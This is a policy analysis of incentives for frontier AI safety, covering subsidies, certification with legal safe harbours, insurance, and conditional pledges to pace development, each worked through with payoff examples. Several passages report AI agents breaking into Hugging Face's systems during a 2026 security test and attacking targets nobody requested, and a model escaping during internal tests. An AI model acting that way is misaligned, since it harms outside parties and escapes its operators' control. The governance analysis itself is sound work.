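Paying developers for the cost of their safety work would not remove the temptation to skip it. In the earlier payoff example, safety checks cost 10, and a developer that skipped them gained 35. If the government pays the full 10, the developer still gains 25 by skipping, because most of the gain comes from taking a rival's customers. The government would have to pay for the lost time as well as the checks, which could mean giving billions to some of the world's richest companies.

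A subsidy can also pay for work that a developer was going to do anyway. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. A company with a grant for safety research has an incentive to count such work as safety research, and officials would struggle to separate it from commercial work.

Public money probably does more good when it pays for methods that every developer can use. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with grants of up to £1 million and donated computing power. If such research produced a test that took five days instead of 45, a careful developer would fall less far behind its rivals by running it. All developers would then be less tempted to skip the test, including those that never applied for a grant.

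Free computing power appeals to universities and small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's most powerful public computers for AI when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 specialised chips, while a leading developer has hundreds of thousands. Access to such a machine would not persuade a frontier developer to change its rules, but it can help outsiders study the developers' models.

With a prize, the government pays only for results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It ended in August 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. In the final, the teams' systems found 77% and repaired 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

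DARPA could score the contest fairly because it knew where the flaws were, but nobody could list all the ways a powerful model might escape its operators' control. A prize can therefore pay for a better tool, but it is a poor way to reward a developer for being careful over several years.

### How the rewards compare

| Reward | Why a developer would join | What it risks by breaking the rules | Who has little reason to join |
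|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler compliance | Meeting the law costs less | Fines, or restrictions on sales | Companies outside the law's reach |
| Contracts | Sales, and a good reference for other customers | The contract, and damages for false claims | Companies that need no government business |
| Waivers | An earlier launch, or faster building | The waiver, if officials can still withdraw it | Companies with few rules to escape |
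| Subsidies and prizes | Money | Repayment of a grant; a prize pays only for finished work | The richest developers |

Simpler compliance has the best record on the participation condition, though much of that is due to the law behind it. Contracts look strongest on the compliance condition because the government can stop paying and recover damages, but officials still have to notice a breach. Waivers and grants are weaker because a company may already have launched its product or spent the money by the time anyone discovers it. Prizes largely avoid this problem but do not govern conduct after they are awarded.

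A government could attach several of these rewards to the same safety standard. In the payoff example, a developer needed a reward of 35 to join. Easier compliance worth 5, contracts worth 15 and faster permits worth 15 would together be enough. A developer caught breaking the rules would lose all three. If officials caught only half of all breaches, the developer would need to face a further penalty of 35.

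This would also give officials much more power over developers. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to punish a company for keeping a limit, and a government that also controlled the company's permits could punish it more effectively. Developers would have more reason to trust such a scheme if a statute set the standard in advance and an independent body decided who had met it.

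## Certification in return for legal protection, and insurance

A government can also reward safe developers with protection in court and leave private experts to decide which developers have earned it. Legislators call these experts independent verification organisations. They are private bodies, approved by a government, that certify developers against a safety standard. The bargain works as follows:

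1. A legislature tells an agency or commission to approve certifiers.
2. Would-be certifiers show the agency their expertise, their methods and their independence from the industry.
3. A developer that wants a certificate picks a certifier, pays it and lets it examine the company's models and safety practices.
4. The certifier issues a certificate if the developer meets the standard, and repeats the examination regularly.
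5. If someone sues the developer over harm from a model, the certificate helps its defence.
6. A developer that breaks the standard can lose its certificate, and a careless certifier can lose its approval.

Legislators have disagreed most about how much the certificate should protect the developer. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. If certification brings full immunity, the hospital loses even if the developer was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital produces evidence to the contrary. Under the weakest rule, the certificate is one piece of evidence among others. All three are forms of safe harbour, meaning full or partial legal protection for those who meet a stated standard.

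### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving certified developers legal immunity when customers misuse their models. Ball was a fellow of Fathom, a non-profit that turned the idea into model legislation. He argues that courts are a bad place to write safety rules for AI, because judges and juries have no special knowledge of it and only about half of the money paid in injury cases reaches the victims. He also compares AI developers to phone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue because nobody could run a phone network while paying for every crime committed over it. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a phone line, might help someone plan a fraud. Ball also acknowledges that phone and power companies accept heavy regulation along with their protection.

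Ball favours private certifiers because they could rewrite a standard as soon as the technology changed, without waiting for a legislature, and could specialise in particular kinds of model. If several competed, developers could leave one whose rules had become needlessly expensive. Developers would join for the immunity, and he thinks a certificate might also help them sell to cautious business customers.

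The immunity would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. A company whose model escaped during internal tests and attacked outsiders, as happened in the break-ins of summer 2026, would therefore still be liable. Ball's plan removes liability mainly for crimes by customers and leaves it in place for some of the accidents that most worry safety researchers.

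Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier. To deter this, he proposes that if the government revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body loses immunity. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. But officials may hesitate to use such a broad penalty. If one certifier served three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence over one client's failure would also remove the other two's immunity, however careful they had been.

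Ball would accept weaker versions of the safe harbour, such as immunity only for incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage. He expects that some developers would not join if the protection were too weak.

### What the states have adopted

California came close to adopting something stronger than Ball's plan. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, originally gave anyone sued over a certified model near-total immunity for injuries and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers,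 since not knowing about them would help show that any harm was unintentional. The analysis also points out that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

Lawyers for injured consumers opposed the bill, as one would expect, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet. The two business groups complained that the bill's terms were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. They opposed the bill even though it offered a very generous reward, but they do not speak for frontier developers in particular.

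The protection then shrank at each stage.

| Measure | Effect of certification in court |
|---|---|
| SB 813 as of March 2025 | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as of May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence can overturn |
| SB 813 as signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| Connecticut's pilot, from July 2027 to June 2030 | Evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage |
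| Virginia's study | None so far; a state commission is examining the model |

The California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for certifiers, but developers don't have to use a certifier. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors.

SB 813 offers developers only a small reward because courts could already consider evidence that a developer had followed a good standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards carry legal weight even without a statute, since American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not just by what is common. The law may make it easier for a developer to argue that it acted reasonably, but it hardly changes how much the developer could lose.

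Connecticut's legislators also backed away from a full safe harbour. The state Senate replaced a safe harbour programme in a larger AI bill with a pilot of up to five certifiers, according to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended April bill. Each certifier must propose an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it. A developer cannot use its certificate in court if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a correction the certifier required. The certificate also has no effect when the attorney general sues. The governor signed the bill in May.

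Connecticut plans to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which should provide the first real evidence on whether developers will join. The pilot will be a hard test of the idea, because an advantage in the courts of one small state matters little to a company that operates worldwide.

### How legal protection can reduce care

In the earlier payoff example, a developer gained more by skipping its safety checks when it bore less of the accident loss. A safe harbour reduces the developer's share of that loss, so it increases the temptation to be careless. It makes people safer only if the certification standard adds more safety than the reduced liability removes.

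Suppose a model's expected harm to outsiders is 50. Three precautions would cost the developer 1, 3 and 5, and each would reduce that harm by 10. If the developer expects to pay for 40% of any harm, each precaution saves it 4 in compensation, so it takes only the two cheaper ones. Now suppose a certifier requires the two more expensive precautions but not the cheapest, because only the developer's engineers know about that one. The table shows what happens under different legal rules.

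| Legal effect of certification | Share of harm the developer pays | Harm prevented | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | 40% | 20 | 16 |
| Evidence for the court to weigh | 35% | 30 | 16 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 20% | 30 | 13 |
| Full immunity | 0% | 20 | 8 |

Full immunity halves the developer's costs but prevents no more harm than having no certification, because the developer takes the two precautions that the certifier requires and drops the third. Under the weakest rule, the developer takes all three but saves nothing by being certified, so even a small fee would deter it from seeking certification. The presumption works best with these numbers, because it leaves the developer enough liability to make the cheapest precaution worthwhile and still cuts its costs by 3.

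The result depends on how good the standard is. If the certifier required only the most expensive precaution, immunity would prevent 10 units of harm, while the presumption would prevent 20, the same as no certification. This matters for AI because the people who build a model often notice its dangers first. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's expert report, makes a related argument that liability rises automatically with the risk and lets companies choose the cheapest effective precautions.

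The 40% in the example may be too high. According to Noema, a developer is generally liable under current law only if it failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions for frontier models are well established. If liability has little effect on developers now, a safe harbour would make them only slightly less careful, but few would join a demanding scheme to get it. Supporters of a safe harbour therefore can't argue both that it would do the public almost no harm and that developers would make large sacrifices to earn it.

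### Who chooses and pays the certifier

Under most of these plans, a developer chooses its certifier and pays it, so a strict certifier may lose the customer to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and many of the top-rated ones later failed. Certifiers of frontier AI would have only a handful of possible customers, so losing one could ruin a certifier.

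Evaluators already depend on developers in other ways. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use of their models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for them. An investigator that needs its subject's help to afford an investigation is in a weak position, and Tech Policy Press describes many AI assessors as small organisations with the same problem. OpenAI's payment does not, however, show that METR was lenient.

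California's law lets a certifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but a certifier can still worry about whether the developer will hire it again next year.

An experiment with pollution auditors suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The changes were made together, so the experiment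 cannot show which mattered most. An AI agency could copy all of them at little expense, but random assignment would require several certifiers able to examine a frontier model.

Poor tests, as well as money, might make a certificate misleading. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, warned in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. If certificates carried legal immunity, even an honest certifier with poor tests would protect companies more than people.

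Federal proposals differ on these points. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed certifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft that preceded the Act with plans from Anthropic and OpenAI, and rates OpenAI's as the weakest because developers would hire auditors that no government had licensed. It also objects that OpenAI's plan would have a federal centre set only the audit method, while the other two would have the centre decide what counts as safe enough. Fathom campaigns for licensed certifiers, but this second criticism is sound, because an auditor could follow the method perfectly and still pass a dangerous model.

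ARI (2026) proposes that the government itself test models and inspect developers from the start. Private certifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This avoids the conflict of interest, but it requires expertise that the government is short of, which is why Ball proposed private certifiers.

### Regulatory markets

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea of regulatory markets, which inspired Ball's proposal. In such a market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The main differences from Ball's plan are that companies cannot opt out and that the government, not the certifier,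 defines the outcomes.

Whether these regulators stay vigilant depends on how the government pays them. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches can fail because companies learn how thorough their regulator is. They behave well under a thorough one, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

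Suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator 4, and companies cheat only when their regulator is lax. If regulators earn a bounty of 20 for catching a breach, a thorough regulator catches nobody and loses 4. A lax one also catches nobody, because it doesn't look, but it loses nothing. Now suppose the government instead pays every regulator 10 and takes the money back if it discovers a breach the regulator missed. A thorough regulator keeps 6. If the government discovers half of the missed breaches, a lax one keeps 5 on average, so a thorough regulator earns more.

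If the government discovers fewer than 40% of the breaches a private regulator misses, the regulator again earns more by being lax. A regulatory market therefore reduces how much inspection a government has to do, but the government still needs its own experts to check the private regulators' work.

### An industry body under a public agency

American securities brokers have a different arrangement, supervised self-regulation. Federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they fund. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and supervises it.

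Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body for AI. It could require every leading developer to let outside experts attack a model before release. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Safety staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules, and industry funding would pay salaries that the government cannot match.

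A developer could not switch to a more lenient body, because there would be only one. Compulsory membership would also bind rivals that might otherwise skip safety checks to win customers. But a few large developers with board seats might write rules that suit themselves and burden new competitors. Mark accepts this risk, but replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas this body would work in public.

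The financial record gives some reason for caution, because FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission both examined Bernard Madoff's firm and neither uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. A body like FINRA also needs a law to make membership compulsory, so it is not an option for developers that want to avoid legislation or for advisers who have given up on getting it passed.

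### Insurers in place of certifiers

Some critics prefer insurance to certification. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, makes the main objection to certification, which is that certifiers have a financial reason to go easy on the developers who select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claims, whereas a certifier keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model.

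Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that covers all of it needs an annual premium of at least $20 million. If better testing halves the risk, the premium can fall by $10 million, so a test that costs $6 million pays for itself. The insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that does not test at all.

This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise it has to charge both an average price, which invites the same adverse selection as Responsible Care. The insurer also has to cover enough of the damage. If the policy pays at most $50 million, halving the risk reduces expected claims by only $500,000 a year, so the lower premium alone no longer justifies the $6 million test.

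Insurance has improved safety in other fields. CSIS, a Washington think tank, mentions in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that American fire insurers founded the body that still writes many fire codes, and that car insurers paid for crash tests that changed how manufacturers design cars. LawAI explains why insurers may do more than their customers would. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. The author works for an AI insurer, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

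Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and asked little about their customers' security. By reimbursing ransoms, the insurers may even have helped finance more attacks. An insurer that competes for customers has some of the same reasons as a certifier to be lenient, at least until claims arrive. Where disasters are rare, it might collect premiums for years before finding out that its standards were too low.

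### What AI policies cover in 2026

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. CSIS reports that by April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Many older policies still cover AI because they don't mention it, and insurers still offer some protection against physical injury and property damage.

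Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but usually for no more than $25–50 million per customer. Munich Re, for example, agrees on a target error rate for an AI system and pays if the system performs worse. Such policies mostly suit companies that use AI. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. In the example with the $1 billion disaster, halving the risk would lower the premium on a $300 million policy by $3 million, only half the price of the test.

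The limits are low partly because insurers lack data on which to base a price. Past losses from AI's false or faked content range from 812 Canadian dollars, after an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who faked its executives. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI. Licensed certifiers could help with this, which is why CSIS recommends them. Fortune (2026) published a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, that insurers need an assessment from someone they trust before they can price catastrophic risks. Certification and insurance could therefore work together. An insurer would have more reason than a developer to pick a strict certifier, because it would pay for the certifier's mistakes.

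### Losses beyond any insurer's means

Insurers normally rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, it pays about ten claims in a typical year, or $100 million. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, a single defect could hit all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes as a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. An insurer with $500 million in reserve could easily survive the independent losses but would go bankrupt if the shared model failed.

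Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident at a price utilities could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under it, each plant now buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all operators share further damages up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This shared liability is one reason operators accept INPO's inspections.

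The Act also limits what operators have to pay. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima accident cost more than $160 billion. An American operator would not have to pay for most of a disaster of that size, so the limit is a safe harbour, and it can make operators less careful in the same way that immunity can make a certified developer less careful.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS objects that there are few reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of businesses use each leading AI model in different ways. This objection is a good one for ordinary business losses, but it is weaker for disasters that begin inside a developer, such as a model escaping, because there are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators.

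Developers could share such losses without waiting for Congress. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. With their own money at stake, the members would enforce standards, review one another's incidents and jointly fund safety research. Two of the paper's three authors founded an AI insurance company, so they have an interest in the idea. But many of the largest American law firms, which compete fiercely, already insure one another through such mutual companies (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2025). The same post predicts that AI developers will do so too if the law makes each of them pay for part of the damage the others cause.

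A mutual insurer with five or six members would still have limited funds. A $100 billion disaster would cost each of five members $20 billion, and the member that caused it might already be bankrupt. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Investors would demand higher payments from a developer that looked dangerous, which would reward safety if they could judge how safe each developer was.

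Only governments could cover larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI disasters directly and charge each large developer a compulsory premium based on its risk. The public would probably have to pay for much of a huge disaster anyway, so the government may as well collect premiums and use them to encourage caution. But it would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and developers would lobby for a low figure. Trout also concedes that governments could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. No payment afterwards could compensate for that, so insurance can reduce the risk only through the premiums and conditions it imposes beforehand.

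## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A conditional pledge changes what a developer can expect from its rivals, whereas insurance, certificates and government rewards change what it gains from its own safety work. The developer promises some restraint, such as delaying a model until it passes a test, only if named rivals make or keep the same promise. If they don't, the developer is free to carry on, so it never has to fall behind alone.

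Anthropic moved towards this kind of pledge in 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause on its own. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quoted a statement by the company's Anthropic Institute that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers also did so "in a verifiable manner".

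### When a conditional pledge pays

When each developer in the earlier payoff example bears 20 of the expected accident loss, each gets 90 if both do the safety checks and 80 if both skip them. A developer that does the checks while its rival skips them gets only 60, so promising to do them regardless of what the rival does is risky. With a conditional pledge, the developer gets 90 if the rival joins and 80 if it refuses, so making the offer leaves it no worse off than if both skipped the checks.

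Each developer is still tempted to cheat, because secretly skipping the checks earns it 110. Suppose the two developers face this choice with every new model, and the honest one stops checking once it discovers a breach. If discovery takes one model, the cheat gains 20 once and then loses 10 on every later model, so cheating is unprofitable if at least three more models follow. If discovery takes two models, the cheat gains 40, and honesty is more profitable only if at least five more follow. Fast detection can therefore partly replace a penalty, but not if a single breach would win the whole race, because the cheat would then have no later profits to lose.

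If each developer bears only 5 of the loss, each gets 90 when both check and 95 when both skip, so neither wants to make a pledge, and better verification would not change that.

A developer's call for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that it would gain from one. If it expects its rivals to refuse, it can get credit for the offer without having to slow down.

### What the pledge has to specify

A working pledge needs a trigger, a list of parties, a measure of compliance, a way to verify it, and a rule for what happens after a breach. Suppose five named developers promise not to train any model beyond an agreed capability level until outside experts confirm that such models can be monitored reliably. The promise takes effect once all five have signed. Evaluators inside each company check its large training runs every week. If they find a breach and the offender does not stop within 30 days,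 the other four may resume.

Leaving any of these parts out of a pledge gives a developer an excuse not to keep it. Without a list of parties, for example, the developer could say the condition had not been met because some small company abroad had not joined. The Anthropic Institute added that a credible pause must specify what ends it and who settles disputes.

Enforcing the breach rule can hurt the developer that punishes a cheat. In the model of Han and colleagues, some developers keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. If every developer did this, breaches would go unpunished. Having an outside body impose the penalty avoids this problem. For instance, each developer could deposit money with that body and lose it after a breach. In the payoff example, where a developer gains 20 by cheating secretly, a deposit of 40 would be enough if evaluators caught half of all breaches.

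### If-then commitments, coordinated pauses and assurance contracts

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to add certain safeguards or stop training if tests show that its own model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies' safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. A developer that keeps one may have to stop training while its rivals continue.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to link several developers' commitments, which they call coordinated pausing. In Felstead's account, it has five steps:

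1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for a remedy.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pledge among developers to stop when a similar model fails a test protects the developer that finds a danger first, because its rivals stop too. It also gives each company some power over the others. A developer whose model is far behind could fail a test and halt the leader, so a neutral party has to decide which models are similar enough for the pledge to apply.

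Assurance contracts deal with the problem of who goes first. If two developers each promise to slow down once the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their promise. Under an assurance contract, each signs in advance, and the promise binds all signatories at once when enough have signed. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Similarly, the 1987 ozone treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted.

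The hard part is choosing how many developers must sign before the pledge takes effect. If all five must sign, none can stay out and profit from the others' restraint, because its refusal cancels the deal. But that also gives the most reluctant company a veto. If four signatures are enough, the fifth company can stay out and take customers from the other four.

| Design | What starts the restraint | What happens if rivals refuse | Main difficulty |
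|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A test of the developer's own model | The developer stops alone | Strong pressure to abandon the promise |
| Coordinated pausing | A failed test at any member | Non-members carry on | Deciding which other models must stop |
| Assurance contract | Enough signatures | Nobody is bound | Choosing how many signatures are enough |

The three designs can work together. Developers could sign an assurance contract that commits them to coordinated pausing, with if-then commitments as the triggers.

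### What developers offered in late 2026

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents, when they broke into Hugging Face, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but made the limits on pace depend on the rest of the industry.

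Several rivals responded within a day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as an opponent. But the supporters agreed to very different things. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Musk only posted "Dario is right". *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join a joint slowdown.

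The most specific offers came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on better models. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would thus accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too, which gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to it.

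In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

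Also on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in an essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside verifier. If rivals first learned of the pause from the essay, the news came too late to persuade them to pause as well. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

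### Choosing a measure

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that could serve as a trigger. He suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A loss of 0.99, roughly OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, means that the model typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 37%. The Rupture Brief says OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

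Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that more transformative abilities will appear at a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, leaving little time to negotiate.

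Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he doubted that loss would be enough on its own. Each company measures loss on its own private computer code, so their figures are not comparable. The companies also split text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word, which lowers the loss on each fragment. If two models each have a total loss of 1.5 on a word, one that splits it into two fragments scores 0.75 per fragment and one that splits it into three scores 0.5, although they predict the word equally well. A neutral body could fix both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character.

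A more serious problem is that loss does not reflect later training. Developers train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit on pretraining would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the delay to find better training methods and advance faster afterwards.

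Developers could cheat on the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so would score poorly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, especially alongside other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are harder to reduce to a single limit, but a developer would find it harder to evade all three.

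Any measure needs someone to check it. Amodei's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Members of a pact could accept these removals if evaluators only had to report whether a company had kept its promise. But they would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and METR said that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

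Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

### Why competition law stands in the way

American law may prohibit the agreement between developers that would make these pledges work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. If five bakers agree to bake less bread, its price rises, and a court will not consider whether eating less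 bread is good for people. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models also limits output.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might treat AI more leniently, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company that relied on that leniency could spend years in court and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

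The antitrust risk depends on how the pledge is designed. A developer that pauses by its own decision faces little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. A formal pact carries the most. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The notices, inspections and penalties that make a pact effective would also help prove in court that it existed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even milder cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information about safety.

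Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver allowing certain safety conversations between competitors. The government would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

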